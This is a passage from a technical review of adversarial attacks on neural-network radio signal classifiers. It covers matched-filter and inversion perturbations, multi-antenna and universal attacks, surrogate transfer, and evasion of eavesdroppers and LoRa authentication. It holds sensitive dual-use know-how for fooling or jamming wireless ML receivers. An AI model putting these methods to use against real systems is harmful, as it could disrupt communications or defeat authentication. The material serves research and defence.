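| 0.25 | 0.01 | (0.15, 0.99) | 0.84 |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | (0.60, 0.80) | 2.12 |
| 3.2 | 1 | (0.97, 0.26) | 3.00 |
| very large | very large | (0.99, 0.13) | 3.03 |

The gain never falls as λ grows, and this is true for any diagonal channel, so under the linear approximation there is no reason to stop short of the matched filter. Kim tunes γ by trying several values and finds that γ = 1.2 makes a stronger attack than γ = 1, which is the direction the formula predicts. (An earlier version of the work, Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels*, reports the same comparison but labels the tuned parameter λ.)

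A base station that serves several users can invert the channel to stop each user's signal from interfering with the others, though this uses power less efficiently. According to Björnson and colleagues, matched filtering works best when noise is the main problem, inversion works best when interference is the main problem, and regularised inversion covers the range between them. The attacker in Kim's model has only one receiver, so it doesn't need to invert the channel to prevent interference between users.

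### What arrives at the receiver

Kim calls the matched-filter design the maximum received perturbation power (MRPP) attack and says that the channel doesn't affect its direction. This is true of each sample's phase. After transmission, sample i is proportional to |hᵢ|²gᵢ, which has the same phase as gᵢ because |hᵢ|² is real and positive. But the samples' relative sizes change, so only inversion preserves the direction of the whole vector. In the example, the gradient is (3, 4) and the matched filter's received perturbation is (0.99, 0.01), 52° away.

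The name is also slightly inaccurate, because the matched filter does not maximise received power. To do that, the attacker would put the entire budget into the sample with the strongest channel. In the example this means transmitting (1, 0), which gives a received power of 1 and a gain in the loss of 3.00. The matched filter gives a received power of 0.98 and a gain of 3.03.

The matched filter is optimal only for the linearised loss. It concentrates the received perturbation in the samples with strong channels, and a large change to a few samples could move the input to a region where the gradient is different. Inversion distributes the received perturbation according to the gradient, but so little of it arrives that the linear approximation is less likely to fail. Only an experiment can show which method raises the true loss more at a realistic budget.

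### When the channel is the same for every sample

If all the hᵢ equal the same number c, inversion and the matched filter produce the same perturbation. Dividing the gradient by c and multiplying it by c* give vectors with the same direction, and scaling both to the power limit gives them the same length. The two designs therefore differ only when the fading varies within one input.

Real fading varies little during one input. An input from RML2016.10a lasts 128 microseconds, according to *Sequential Convolutional Recurrent Neural Networks for Fast Automatic Modulation Classification* (2019). A car at 30 metres per second moves about 4 millimetres in that time. The wavelength at a carrier frequency of 2 GHz is 15 centimetres, and the car must move a sizeable fraction of that distance before the channel changes substantially. Kim's formula instead gives each of the input's 128 samples its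 own random fading value.

The table compares the designs under different kinds of fading, giving each design's linearised gain as a share of the matched filter's. The figures assume 128 samples, gradient components of equal magnitude and Rayleigh fading, the standard model for a signal that arrives by many reflected paths.

| Fading within one input | Ignore the channel | Invert the channel | Matched filter |
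|---|---|---|---|
| One value for all samples | from −1 to 1, depending on the phase | 1 | 1 |
| Independent magnitudes, no rotation | 0.89 | about 0.4 | 1 |
| Independent magnitudes and phases | about 0.06, positive or negative | about 0.4 | 1 |

With a constant channel, the attacker only has to correct for phase, because the channel's magnitude doesn't affect the choice of δ. A phase rotation of 90° cancels the gain in loss completely, and a larger one makes it negative. When each sample has its own random phase, an unadjusted perturbation arrives scrambled, and the samples' contributions to the loss mostly cancel. Inverting the channel does worse because a few of the 128 samples nearly always have a very weak channel, and compensating for them uses most of the power.

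Inversion and the matched filter can still give different perturbations when the channel is constant, if it has echoes. Suppose each transmitted sample arrives once at full strength and again one sample later at half strength. H is then no longer diagonal, but the derivation doesn't require it to be. Component i of Hᴴg is gᵢ + 0.5gᵢ₊₁, so the attacker sets each sample using the gradient at both received samples it affects. This channel strengthens some frequencies and weakens others, and inversion again wastes power on the weak ones.

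Many modern systems use orthogonal frequency-division multiplexing (OFDM), which divides a signal among narrow frequency bands called subcarriers. Gao and colleagues show that if the echoes stay constant during one OFDM symbol, the channel becomes diagonal again, with one value per subcarrier. These values can differ greatly at the same instant, so a diagonal channel with varying entries is more realistic when the entries represent subcarriers than when they represent 128 consecutive moments.

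### Kim's attacks in detail

The targeted version uses Sadeghi and Larsson's search over classes and step lengths but replaces the plain gradient with the matched-filter direction. The printed algorithm starts the search at P, although the longest permitted step is √P. Kim then transmits at full power, while noting that this is not always best because the network's decision boundaries are so irregular.

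The untargeted version is iterative. In each of E rounds, the attacker computes the gradient at the current input and shifts the input by a step of power P/E. The attacker then adds up the steps and rescales the sum to power P, since only one perturbation can be sent. Because a step's length is the square root of its power, ten steps of power P/10 in the same direction have a combined length of about 3.2√P, so the later gradients can come from points well outside the budget. Steps of length √P/E would avoid this.

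Kim also tests a "naive" untargeted attack, which takes each step along the plain gradient. The attack uses the channel to compute the input's new position, but not to set the direction.

### The simulations

Kim tested the attacks on VT-CNN2 with RML2016.10a at an SNR of 10 dB, using half the dataset for training and half for testing. The attacker's channel combined three effects. Path loss weakened the signal over ten times a reference distance, with an exponent of 2.7 to represent a city. Shadowing, a random factor from a log-normal distribution, stood for obstacles. Rayleigh fading came on top. Kim gives the results as curves of accuracy against PNR, and they put the attacks in this order:

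- The attack that ignored the channel did little more than no attack at all when the PNR was low.
- Among the targeted attacks, inversion was clearly weaker than the matched filter.
- The naive untargeted attack did poorly compared with the others.
- The untargeted matched filter was the strongest attack at most PNR values.

The linear approximation predicts the ranking of the matched filter, inversion and the unadjusted attack when phases are random. It also indicates that ignoring the channel fails mainly because of the phase changes. If fading changed only the samples' magnitudes, the unadjusted attack would keep 89% of the matched filter's gain. The approximation predicts only the loss, but the measured accuracies agree with it, which suggests that the matched filter kept its advantage despite concentrating the perturbation in strong samples.

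Kim attributes the untargeted attack's success to its freedom of direction, since a targeted attack on 11 modulations can choose among only 10 directions and an untargeted one has no such restriction. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a single untargeted gradient gives only one direction, a blend of the directions towards the rival classes. The freedom comes from recomputing the gradient, which the targeted attacks never do. The attacks therefore differ in both their goal and the number of gradients they use, so the comparison does not show that a single untargeted step would beat a single targeted one.

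As expected, the matched filter did more harm at the same PNR when the SNR was lower, because the perturbation was then stronger relative to the signal.

The curves do not reliably show how much power an attacker would need. Path-loss exponents for cities usually describe power, but Kim's formula applies 2.7 to the amplitude, which cuts the perturbation's power by 54 dB over the simulated distance. If PNR referred to transmitted power, a perturbation sent at the same power as the noise would typically arrive hundreds of thousands of times weaker than the noise and could hardly fool the classifier. The curves make more sense if PNR refers to received power or if the simulation rescaled the channel. Either way, the ranking of inversion, the matched filter and the unadjusted attack stays the same, because a factor common to all samples affects the three attacks equally.

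### Later tests of channel knowledge

Gao and colleagues combined the matched-filter direction with an iterative attack that averages gradients over randomly altered copies of the signal. On RML2016.10a, their attack fooled a one-dimensional convolutional network on 79.9% of signals, compared with 68.7% for the same attack without channel information. This is a difference of 11.2 percentage points, which their abstract reports as a relative improvement of 16.3%. Against a two-dimensional network, the rates were 80.5% and 67.6%. They also found that inverting the channel was less effective than using the matched filter.

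These figures are hard to interpret as evidence about fading because Gao and colleagues describe the channel as Gaussian. If it only added Gaussian noise, H would be the identity and knowing it could not help, so either the test included fading or the improvement came from another difference between the attacks. Their attack also clips the received perturbation to a fixed range, which is not the same as limiting the transmitted power.

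The attacker must recalculate a matched filter whenever the channel changes. *Intelligent Disruption* (2026) replaces this calculation with a generative network that takes the channel as input and produces a perturbation for it. It attacks autoencoder links, in which one neural network encodes the message and another, trained with it, decodes it. The attacker still has to know the channel, but no longer has to compute a gradient for each transmission.

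Fading also makes it harder to tell how many errors the attack causes, because a badly faded link produces errors anyway. *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications* (2026) therefore measures how much the error rate rises compared with the same channel without an attack. In its simulations, the channel's impairments could weaken the perturbation's effect even when the total error rate was high.

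### One perturbation for several receivers

A radio transmission reaches every receiver in range, so a single perturbation might fool several classifiers at once. Kim gives the example of an authentication system with sensors in different places. Each receiver k has its own channel Hₖ and gradient gₖ. An attacker who gives receiver k the weight wₖ can maximise the weighted sum of the linearised gains, which is

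Re((w₁H₁ᴴg₁ + w₂H₂ᴴg₂ + …)ᴴδ).

By Cauchy–Schwarz again, the best δ points along the vector in the inner brackets. The attacker computes each receiver's matched-filter vector, takes their weighted sum, and scales it to power P.

Suppose Hᴴg is (3, 0.4) for receiver 1 and (−1, 2) for receiver 2, and P = 1. The matched filter for receiver 1 alone raises the loss by 3.03 at receiver 1 but lowers it by 0.73 at receiver 2. With equal weights, the attacker transmits (0.64, 0.77), which raises the loss by 2.23 at receiver 1 and 0.90 at receiver 2. Giving receiver 2 twice the weight of receiver 1 changes these gains to 1.05 and 1.73. A weighted sum can be large even when one receiver's gain is negative, so the attacker may have to adjust the weights until every receiver makes an error.

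Kim compares two ways of combining the receivers. The joint design computes the weighted sum above for each possible target class and picks the class that fools the most receivers. The individual design prepares a separate attack on each receiver, with its own target class and at full power, and averages the attacks. If the target classes agree, the two designs differ only in their weights, because the individual design scales each attack to the same power and so gives no extra weight to receivers with strong channels or steep gradients.

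The test used two receivers whose networks had the same architecture but different training data, and an attack succeeded only if both receivers made an error. The joint design beat the individual one at every PNR. Equal weights worked best when both channels had the same distribution. When the fading at receiver 2 had twice the variance, weights of ⅔ for receiver 1 and ⅓ for receiver 2 worked best among those tried. The stronger channel already contributes more to the sum, so the weaker one needs the extra weight.

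An attack designed for receiver 1 alone had no effect on receiver 2. The random phases explain this even if the two networks have identical gradients, because each sample of the perturbation reaches receiver 2 rotated by the difference between the two channels' phases, and the samples' contributions cancel. If the channels were constant over the input, all samples would rotate by the same angle, and the attack would also work on receiver 2 whenever that angle was small. Kim's simulation probably makes attacks look more selective than they would be against slowly varying channels.

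### Several antennas for one attacker

An attacker with m antennas can send a different perturbation from each. The receiver gets the sum H₁δ₁ + … + Hₘδₘ, and the limit P applies to the total power. The same derivation gives

δₖ proportional to Hₖᴴg,

with one common scale for all antennas. Each antenna corrects for its own channel, so all the contributions arrive in phase. If the channels are equally strong on average, the effect is the same as multiplying the power by m.

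In *Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Antennas Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classifiers*, Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020) tested four other ways of sharing the power, all based on the targeted matched filter. They used the same dataset, network and type of channel as before, with two antennas in the main comparison.

| How the attacker uses the two antennas | Result compared with one antenna |
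|---|---|
| All power to whichever antenna works best for the whole input | slightly stronger |
| More power to the antenna with the stronger channel | about the same |
| More power to the antenna with the weaker channel | weaker |
| For each sample, all power to the antenna with the stronger channel at that moment | much stronger |

In the second and third rows, each antenna has its own target class. These versions did better than those with a common target when the antennas' channels were independent.

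The success of choosing an antenna for each sample fits the formula. This choice replaces each |hᵢ|² with the larger of two independent values, which under Rayleigh fading is on average 1.5 times as large as a single value. Sending from both antennas at once, with each signal corrected for its own channel, would raise this factor to 2. With four antennas, the factors are 2.1 for choosing one and 4 for sending from all of them.

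The scheme that favours the stronger antenna should come close to this optimum when both antennas share a target, yet it brought no benefit. The reason may be that the printed algorithm multiplies the antennas' amplitudes by weights that add up to 1, although the power limit applies to the squares of the amplitudes. When the two channels are equally strong, each antenna transmits at half amplitude, and therefore a quarter of the permitted power, so together they use only half of the permitted power. This exactly cancels the advantage of having two antennas. If the simulations followed the printed algorithm, they understate what the scheme can do and do not show that choosing one antenna per sample is the best strategy.

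The linearised problem does not explain all the results. When the channels of the two antennas became more correlated, the common-target version of this scheme improved greatly and overtook the version with separate targets. The formula predicts no such improvement, because each antenna corrects for its own channel in either case.

The attacks were more effective when the fading had a larger variance. Kim and colleagues attribute this to greater uncertainty, but the attacker knows the channel in these simulations, and a larger variance also means a stronger channel on average. Giving the attacker more antennas lowered the classifier's accuracy further, though the benefit shrank at high PNR. Dividing the power equally among separate attackers with one antenna each did not help. Those attackers were not synchronised and chose their targets independently, so nothing made their signals reinforce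 one another at the receiver.

The same team later used these schemes for defence. In *Adversarial Machine Learning for NextG Covert Communications Using Multiple Antennas*, Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2022) simulate a friendly jammer that helps a transmitter hide from an eavesdropper. The eavesdropper's network labels 16 samples at a time as signal or noise. The jammer is meant to make the network label the signal as noise without causing too many errors at the intended receiver. In one single-antenna setting, with an SNR of 3 dB and a PNR of −8 dB, the eavesdropper mistook the signal for noise 65% of the time, while the intended receiver got 15% of its bits wrong.

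With two antennas, choosing the stronger one for each sample again hid the signal best. Even picking one of the two at random beat the single-antenna jammer. A random choice between equivalent antennas should do no better than a single antenna, so the single-antenna baseline must have differed in some other way, which makes the benefit of the second antenna uncertain. Adding antennas to the sample-by-sample scheme hid the signal better and reduced the bit errors at the intended receiver. The perturbation fits only the eavesdropper's channel, so the jammer can fool the eavesdropper with less power and disturbs the intended receiver less.

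## What can the attacker do without knowing the channel, the input or the model?

The matched-filter attack requires four things that few attackers would have: the network's weights, the exact signal at the receiver, the channel from the attacker to the receiver, and perfect synchronisation with the transmitter. The linear approximation gives a common measure of what each missing piece costs. Suppose the attacker has only estimates, Ĥ for the channel and ĝ for the gradient, and transmits along Ĥᴴĝ at full power. The linearised gain is then

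√P ‖Hᴴg‖₂ cos φ,

where φ is the angle between Ĥᴴĝ and the correct direction Hᴴg. Using the wrong network or the wrong input makes ĝ inaccurate. A timing error pairs each sample of the perturbation with the wrong sample of the gradient. In every case the attacker keeps the fraction cos φ of the full gain. An attacker who keeps half of the gain needs four times the power to make up the loss. If cos φ is zero or negative, more power does not help.

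### Fading with no average direction

Suppose the attacker knows the gradient and the statistics of the channel, but not the channel's current value. The expected linearised gain is

Re(gᴴ E[H] δ),

where E[H] is the average channel. If this average is not zero, the problem has the same form as before, and the best perturbation points along E[H]ᴴg. But if every phase is equally likely, the average channel is zero, and so is the expected gain of every perturbation. The linear approximation then gives no reason to prefer one direction to another.

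An attack with zero expected gain can still work. In the logistic regression example, suppose the margin is 2 and the perturbation changes it by 4. If the channel flips the perturbation's sign half the time, the margin becomes either −2 or 6. The average loss rises from 0.13 to 1.06, and the label changes half the time. The wrong sign does the attacker little harm, because it only makes the classifier more confident in an answer that was already correct.

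The success rate depends on how fast the channel's phase varies. Suppose the whole input undergoes the same Rayleigh fading, with a single random phase, and the label changes once the gain exceeds half of the matched filter's root-mean-square gain. The matched filter then succeeds 78% of the time and the plain gradient 24%. If each of 128 samples has its own random phase and the gradient's components are equally large, the plain gradient almost never succeeds. When the phase varies slowly, the attacker can also rotate the perturbation by 90° between attempts. One attempt in every four then arrives within 45° of the right phase and keeps at least 71% of the matched filter's gain.

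### A direction without a sign

Kim proposes a way to choose a perturbation from the channel's statistics alone. The attacker simulates N channels, computes a perturbation δ⁽ⁿ⁾ for each, and stacks these perturbations in a matrix. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to find the direction in which data vary most, then finds the unit vector v that maximises

(1/N) ∑ cos²(angle between v and δ⁽ⁿ⁾).

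If each δ⁽ⁿ⁾ is the matched filter for its channel, this cosine is the fraction of the full gain that v keeps on that channel. PCA squares the fraction, so it favours perturbations that have a large effect on the loss, whether they raise or lower it. This makes sense when the phase is random, since the attacker benefits from a large increase and loses little from a large decrease.

Because of the squaring, v and −v get the same score. If the average channel is zero, the two signs work equally well. Otherwise, the attacker can find the better sign by trying both on the simulated channels. Kim's printed algorithm leaves out this check.

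A small example shows which direction PCA chooses. Let g = (3, 4) and P = 1, and suppose the channel independently keeps or flips the sign of each of the two samples. The columns give the linearised gain for each combination of signs.

| Transmitted δ | +, + | +, − | −, + | −, − |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | −1.4 | 1.4 | −5 |
| PCA (0, 1) | 4 | −4 | 4 | −4 |
| Matched filter, channel known | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

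PCA puts all the power into the sample with the larger gradient, which avoids cancellation between samples. If the label changes at a gain of 3, PCA succeeds half the time and the plain gradient a quarter of the time. If it changes at 4.5, PCA never succeeds, while the plain gradient still succeeds a quarter of the time. The direction with the largest average squared gain is therefore not always the most likely to fool the classifier. If the channel instead flips both samples together, PCA returns the plain gradient or its negative.

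It is unclear from Kim's description whether the simulated channel has a zero average. Kim draws the fading values from a Rayleigh distribution, which covers only positive numbers and has a mean of about 1.25 at the stated scale. Taken literally, this means the channel would never rotate a sample, so an attacker who did not know the channel could transmit the plain gradient and keep about 89% of the matched filter's gain. PCA would return nearly the same direction. But Kim also defines the channel values as complex numbers and reports that the attack that ignored the channel barely worked at low power. Both suggest random phases and a zero average. In that case, the PCA attack has no first-order advantage on average, and any success must come from chance alignment or from the curvature of the loss.

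### The camera as a channel

A camera also alters the perturbation before it reaches the classifier, but many image attacks still work without any correction. In the printing experiment described earlier, Kurakin and colleagues measured the destruction rate, which is the share of successful adversarial images that the classifier labels correctly again after they are printed and photographed. They tested randomly chosen images and images selected because the attack fooled the classifier with at least 80% confidence before printing.

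| Attack | Random images | Selected images |
|---|---|---|
| Single sign step, ε = 16 | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| Single sign step, ε = 2 | 61.1% | 49.5% |
| Basic iterative method, ε = 16 | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Iterative, least likely class, ε = 16 | 72.2% | 87.5% |

Selecting images helped the single-step attack but made the iterative attacks more fragile. Kurakin and colleagues again attribute this fragility to fine details that the camera loses. They took the photographs by hand under normal indoor lighting.

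They also tested simple distortions separately. Changing the brightness or contrast undid less than 5% of the single-step and basic iterative examples, but blur, noise and JPEG compression could undo 80% to 90% of the iterative ones. Changing the contrast multiplies the perturbation by a positive number, which leaves its direction unchanged. A radio channel can multiply it by a negative number or rotate every sample by a different angle. Attackers can often ignore the camera but not the radio channel, because a camera's average channel is close to a positive multiple of the identity, while the average of a fading radio channel with random phases is zero.

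Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, use the same observation to build an attack. Brightening a pixel in the file also brightens the corresponding pixel in the photograph, so the sign of its gradient should stay the same. At each step, they print the current image, photograph it, compute the gradient at the photograph, and apply the resulting sign step to the digital file as if the printer and camera had changed nothing. This needs no model of the printer or camera, but it takes a new print and photograph for every step.

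The test used six images, and the classifier labelled five of them correctly after printing. With ordinary sign steps at ε = 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, it got none right in digital form but three right after printing. When the attack used the photograph, the classifier got only one right after printing. For 12-step PGD at the same ε, using the photograph reduced the number right after printing from three to zero. The ordinary single-step and iterative attacks did equally well after printing at ε = 4, 8 and 16, so this experiment did not reproduce the single step's advantage, though six images are too few to rule it out. Xu and colleagues note that the method relies on cropping the photograph precisely, since a misaligned pixel gets the wrong gradient.

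### Averaging over distortions

An attacker who cannot measure the distortion can prepare for a range of them. Anish Athalye and colleagues introduced this approach, called expectation over transformation, in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). If T is a random distortion, such as a rotation, a change of scale or added noise, the attacker solves

maximise the average over T of J(T(x + δ), y) such that ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

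In practice the attacker draws several distortions, backpropagates through each one to δ, averages the gradients, takes a step and repeats. Athalye and colleagues treated the rendering of a three-dimensional object as part of the distortion, which let them make physical objects that fooled classifiers from many viewpoints. According to Xu and colleagues, these methods usually need larger perturbations because one pattern has to work under many conditions.

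For a radio channel, the averaged gradient at δ = 0 is E[H]ᴴg. This is zero when the phases are random, so it gives the attacker no direction for a single step from the unperturbed signal, however many channels they simulate. Iterating from a different starting point can still work. In the logistic example with a random sign, the average loss is flat at δ = 0 but rises on both sides, so an attacker who starts slightly away from zero can increase the loss by following the gradient. When the phase is random, expectation over transformation therefore relies on the curvature of the loss, which the fast gradient method ignores.

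### One perturbation for every signal

Even an attacker who knows the channel cannot know the exact received signal in advance. Sadeghi and Larsson avoid this problem with a universal perturbation, which the attacker designs once and adds to every signal:

1. Collect N signals with their correct labels.
2. Compute the loss gradient for each and divide it by its length, so that no signal counts more than another.
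3. Stack the gradients in a matrix and find its first principal direction.
4. Scale this direction to the power limit.

The calculation is the same as for unknown channels, except that each row contains a different signal instead of a different channel. It again leaves the sign undetermined, but the attacker could find it by trying both signs on the collected signals.

Averaging the gradients instead of applying PCA can fail, even though by Cauchy–Schwarz the average gives the largest total linearised gain. In logistic regression, the gradients all lie along the weight vector w, pointing one way for one class and the opposite way for the other. With equally many examples and similar margins in each class, the average is close to zero, while PCA recovers w. A perturbation along w pushes every input towards the same class, so it can fool the classifier on at most one of the two classes. With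 more classes the gradients cancel less completely, but a universal perturbation still has to compromise between signals that need different changes.

With 50 signals, the PCA method found its perturbation in 0.3 seconds. An earlier method by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took 20.5 to 30.5 seconds on the same graphics processor, and was slowest at the lowest powers. It computes a new perturbation for every signal in each round, whereas PCA needs one gradient per signal and a single matrix decomposition. Changing the power limit only rescales the PCA perturbation. This perturbation also fooled the classifier more often than the earlier method's and was far more effective than Gaussian noise of the same power.

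At a PSR of −10 dB, this perturbation cut VT-CNN2's accuracy by half. If the signals had an SNR of 10 dB, as in the timing test, the perturbation was as strong as the noise. A perturbation designed for each signal had reduced accuracy to zero at that power, so the attack is much weaker when the attacker doesn't know the input. Sadeghi and Larsson did not simulate a fading channel in either experiment.

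In *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems*, Bahramali, Nasr and colleagues (2021) assume the attacker knows neither the input nor the channel's phase. They train a generator, a small network that takes a random number and outputs a perturbation. In each training round they rotate the whole perturbation by one random angle, as a slowly varying channel would. They then add it to a batch of signals and adjust the generator to raise the loss. The expected linearised gain is zero here too, but the training uses the actual loss and can exploit its curvature.

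On the same dataset, the generator was not significantly better than Sadeghi and Larsson's single perturbation when the receiver had no defence. The generator has about 6.5 million parameters, compared with the 256 numbers in a universal perturbation. Its main purpose is to make the attack harder to remove. The attack also raised error rates in two other simulated systems, which recover transmitted data instead of identifying the modulation.

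### Timing and frequency errors

A perturbation designed for one signal must line up with that signal in time. If neighbouring components of the gradient are unrelated, a one-sample delay makes the perturbation almost perpendicular to the gradient and removes nearly all the gain.

Sadeghi and Larsson found that their universal perturbation still works despite such delays. When they shifted it by random amounts, wrapping samples that fell off one end around to the other, it did nearly as much damage as the unshifted version. They do not explain why, but part of the reason may be that VT-CNN2's convolutional layers apply the same filters at every position in the signal.

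A real attacker would also produce this kind of shift by transmitting the 128-sample pattern repeatedly. Wherever the receiver's 128-sample window starts, it contains one complete, circularly shifted copy of the pattern, so the attacker does not need to know when the window begins. However, the test covers only whole-sample delays and does not include errors in phase or frequency.

A frequency error is harder to avoid because it makes the perturbation rotate steadily during the input. An input from RML2016.10a lasts 128 microseconds, so a frequency difference of 7.8 kHz rotates the perturbation through a full circle in that time. At a 2 GHz carrier, the attacker's and receiver's oscillators need to differ by only four parts per million to produce this error. If every part of the input contributes equally to the gain, the contributions cancel completely over a full circle.

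### Attacking a surrogate model

A perturbation computed on a surrogate keeps much of its effect on the target if the two networks have similar gradients, as image networks often do. In radio, the attacker's receiver is in a different place from the target's, so the two networks learn from differently distorted signals, which can make their gradients less similar.

Surrogates worked well when this difference was absent. Sadeghi and Larsson computed a universal perturbation on a fully connected network with five hidden layers and used it against VT-CNN2, which is convolutional. With random time shifts added, it was about as effective as one computed on VT-CNN2 itself. Bahramali and colleagues' generator did only slightly worse when they trained it on a substitute network, but they assumed that the attacker had training data from the same distribution as the target's.

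In *Channel Effects on Surrogate Models of Adversarial Attacks against Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020), Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues test an attack without that assumption. In their simulation, a target radio listens for a background transmitter and sends its own signal only if its network classifies the band as empty. The attacker records the background transmitter from another location and labels each recording by whether the target starts to send. The attacker then trains a surrogate on these recordings and tries to make the target mistake an occupied band for an empty one.

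Kim and colleagues kept the attacker 0.5 units from the target and varied its distance from the background transmitter between 0.5 and 1.5 units. The best success rate fell as that distance grew. They attribute this to the mismatch between the two networks' training data. But mismatch cannot be the whole explanation, because the training data had the same distribution as the target's at 1 unit, and the attacker still did better at 0.5 units. The strength of the recorded signal probably matters too, since under their path-loss formula the signal is 26 dB weaker at 1.5 units than at 0.5 units, so a surrogate trained at the greater distance learns from much poorer recordings.

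Too much power also hurt the attack. To make a signal look like noise, the perturbation has to cancel part of it, and a perturbation that is too strong adds energy that the classifier can detect. The attacker cannot easily find the right power with the surrogate, because the surrogate's decision boundary lies in a different place from the target's. Using the surrogate to set the power did worse than always transmitting at the maximum. Success fell further when the attacker computed the gradient at its own received signal instead of the target's.

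Adding hidden layers to the surrogate made almost no difference. The channel therefore mattered more than the architecture in this simulation. However, the task was simple, with two classes and inputs of 16 samples, and the attacker still knew the channel to the target.

Transfer is harder when the two networks perform different tasks. *Adversarial Attack and Defense for LoRa Device Identification and Authentication*, by Sagduyu and Erpek (2024), used recordings of LoRa devices, low-power radios common in sensor networks. One classifier told two devices apart, and the other separated genuine signals from synthetic imitations. They applied the sign method in software at a PSR of −3 dB, so the perturbation had half the signal's power. The table gives the error rates of the convolutional device classifier.

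| Perturbation computed from | Error rate |
|---|---|
| The classifier itself | 98.7% |
| The classifier for the other task | 56.2% |
| The sum of both gradients | 69.4% |

Random guessing between two devices would give an error rate of 50%, so the perturbation from the other task only reduced the classifier to roughly chance accuracy. Summing the gradients recovered only part of the attack's lost effectiveness, but it allows one transmission to attack both classifiers.

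### Which knowledge matters most?

Kim compared attacks on VT-CNN2 that used different amounts of information, at an SNR of 10 dB. In the strongest attack with missing information, the attacker knew the channel but not the input. To build it, Kim trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a few numbers and reconstructs the data from them, on 2,000 perturbations for different signals. Kim then averaged the compressed versions of 40 perturbations, decoded the average and applied the matched filter for the known channel. This attack beat every attack in which the attacker knew only the channel's distribution, and even beat channel inversion, which requires both the channel and the exact input.

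Kim concludes that knowing the channel matters more than knowing the input. The linear approximation supports this for the simulated channel, because gradients for different signals have something in common that a universal perturbation can exploit, whereas independent random phases have no common direction. On a slowly varying channel, the attacker would lack only one phase and could recover much of the gain by trying a few values. The ranking may therefore depend on Kim's assumption that every sample fades independently. The win over channel inversion is weaker evidence about the value of knowing the input, since inversion wastes most of its power on samples that the channel strongly attenuates.

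Kim also tested universal perturbations computed on surrogates. Those from a surrogate with the same architecture but different training data did about as well as an attack that used only the channel's distribution. Those from a surrogate with an extra hidden layer were weaker, and at high power they did about as well as the attack that ignored the channel. In the other simulations, by contrast, the architecture hardly mattered. But in this comparison the attack has little effectiveness left to lose once the attacker no longer knows the channel, so small differences between surrogates are hard to interpret.

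### Transfer to unseen channels

*On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders* tests whether attacks transfer between channels on a more realistic system. Two neural receivers recover data from simulated 5G signals, and a decoder then corrects errors in ten rounds. The paper measures damage by the block error rate, the share of data blocks still wrong after decoding.

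Neither the ordinary fast gradient method nor 100 steps of PGD did better than Gaussian noise of the same power. Each decoding round shrinks the gradient by a factor of about 10 to 100, because the decoder's functions are nearly flat when it is confident. After a few rounds, the gradient is as small as the numerical error and no longer gives a useful direction. The attack becomes effective if its loss also includes the decoder's early rounds, or if it bypasses the decoder and targets the receiver's confidence in each bit.

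With either loss, PGD made practically every block fail on the channel for which it had designed the perturbation. The study then applied the same perturbations to channels the attack had not seen, with these block error rates:

| Receiver | Loss used by PGD | PSR −12 dB | PSR −4 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralReceiver | All decoding rounds | 0.014% | 77% |
| NeuralReceiver | Confidence before decoding | 23% | 76% |
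| DeepRx | All decoding rounds | 0.0014% | 54% |
| DeepRx | Confidence before decoding | 3.0% | 72% |

At low power, perturbations designed through the decoder are so specific to one channel that they hardly work on another. Success on a known channel is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker could do without knowing the channel.

The unseen channel in this test is the one between the legitimate transmitter and the receiver. The study adds the perturbation directly at the antennas and assumes perfect synchronisation, so it does not model a channel from the attacker to the receiver. The transfer test therefore removes the attacker's knowledge of the received input but not of H.

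Part of the attack might still work when the phase is unknown. The perturbations that transferred best were concentrated on the pilots, known symbols that the receiver uses to measure the transmitter's channel. A simple receiver estimates the channel by dividing each received pilot by its known value, so a perturbation added to the pilot causes an error whose size does not depend on the perturbation's phase. DeepRx takes such an estimate as one of its inputs. The study did not test whether corrupting the pilots still works when the perturbation passes through a fading channel.

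## Do these attacks survive real receivers, and what stops them?

Researchers test radio attacks in three ways. The simplest is to add the perturbation to stored signals and run the classifier on the result. A more demanding test uses a simulated link, which adds noise, fading or timing errors before the signal reaches the classifier. In the most convincing test, one radio sends the perturbed signal to another through real amplifiers, filters and converters.

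Few studies in this literature transmitted signals between real radios. Sadeghi and Larsson worked with stored signals, while Kim and Flowers and colleagues simulated a link. Only Xie, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Interception Waveform*, clearly transmitted their perturbed signals. Sagduyu and Erpek recorded real LoRa devices but added the perturbations afterwards in software, so theirs was not a hardware test of the attack.

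### A transmitter that hides its own modulation

Flowers and colleagues simulated a "self-protect" attack, in which a transmitter perturbs its own signal so that an eavesdropper's network cannot identify the modulation. Unlike a separate attacker, the transmitter knows the signal in advance and sends both signal and perturbation from the same antenna, so they stay aligned and pass through the same channel. But the perturbation also reaches the intended receiver, where it can cause bit errors.

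In the simulation, the transmitter cut its signal into pieces of 128 samples, computed a sign perturbation for each piece using the eavesdropper's own network, and rejoined the pieces. The link then added noise and, in some tests, a frequency offset, but no fading. The intended receiver had perfect synchronisation.

Noise often helped the eavesdropper. One BPSK signal with a PSR of −10 dB fooled the network without noise, but at an SNR of 17 dB the network classified it correctly in at least a quarter of 1,000 trials. Once the noise had half the perturbation's power, the correct class had the highest average score. A QPSK signal kept its wrong label despite the noise. In a larger test with BPSK at a PSR of −8 dB, an eavesdropper with a high SNR was wrong nearly every time, but one with an SNR of 10 dB still identified 20% of the signals. The attack therefore works best against an eavesdropper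 who receives the signal clearly. Flowers and colleagues suggest that transmitting at lower power or steering the beam away may be more effective against a distant eavesdropper.

The transmitter can make up for the extra bit errors by sending with more power. For BPSK at a PSR of −8 dB, keeping the bit error rate unchanged requires about 2 dB more power, an increase of nearly 60%. A PSR of −4 dB reduces the eavesdropper's accuracy to zero over a wider range of noise levels, but requires about 4 dB more power, or 2.5 times as much. For QPSK, the transmitter can bring the eavesdropper's accuracy below 20% with 4 dB more power.

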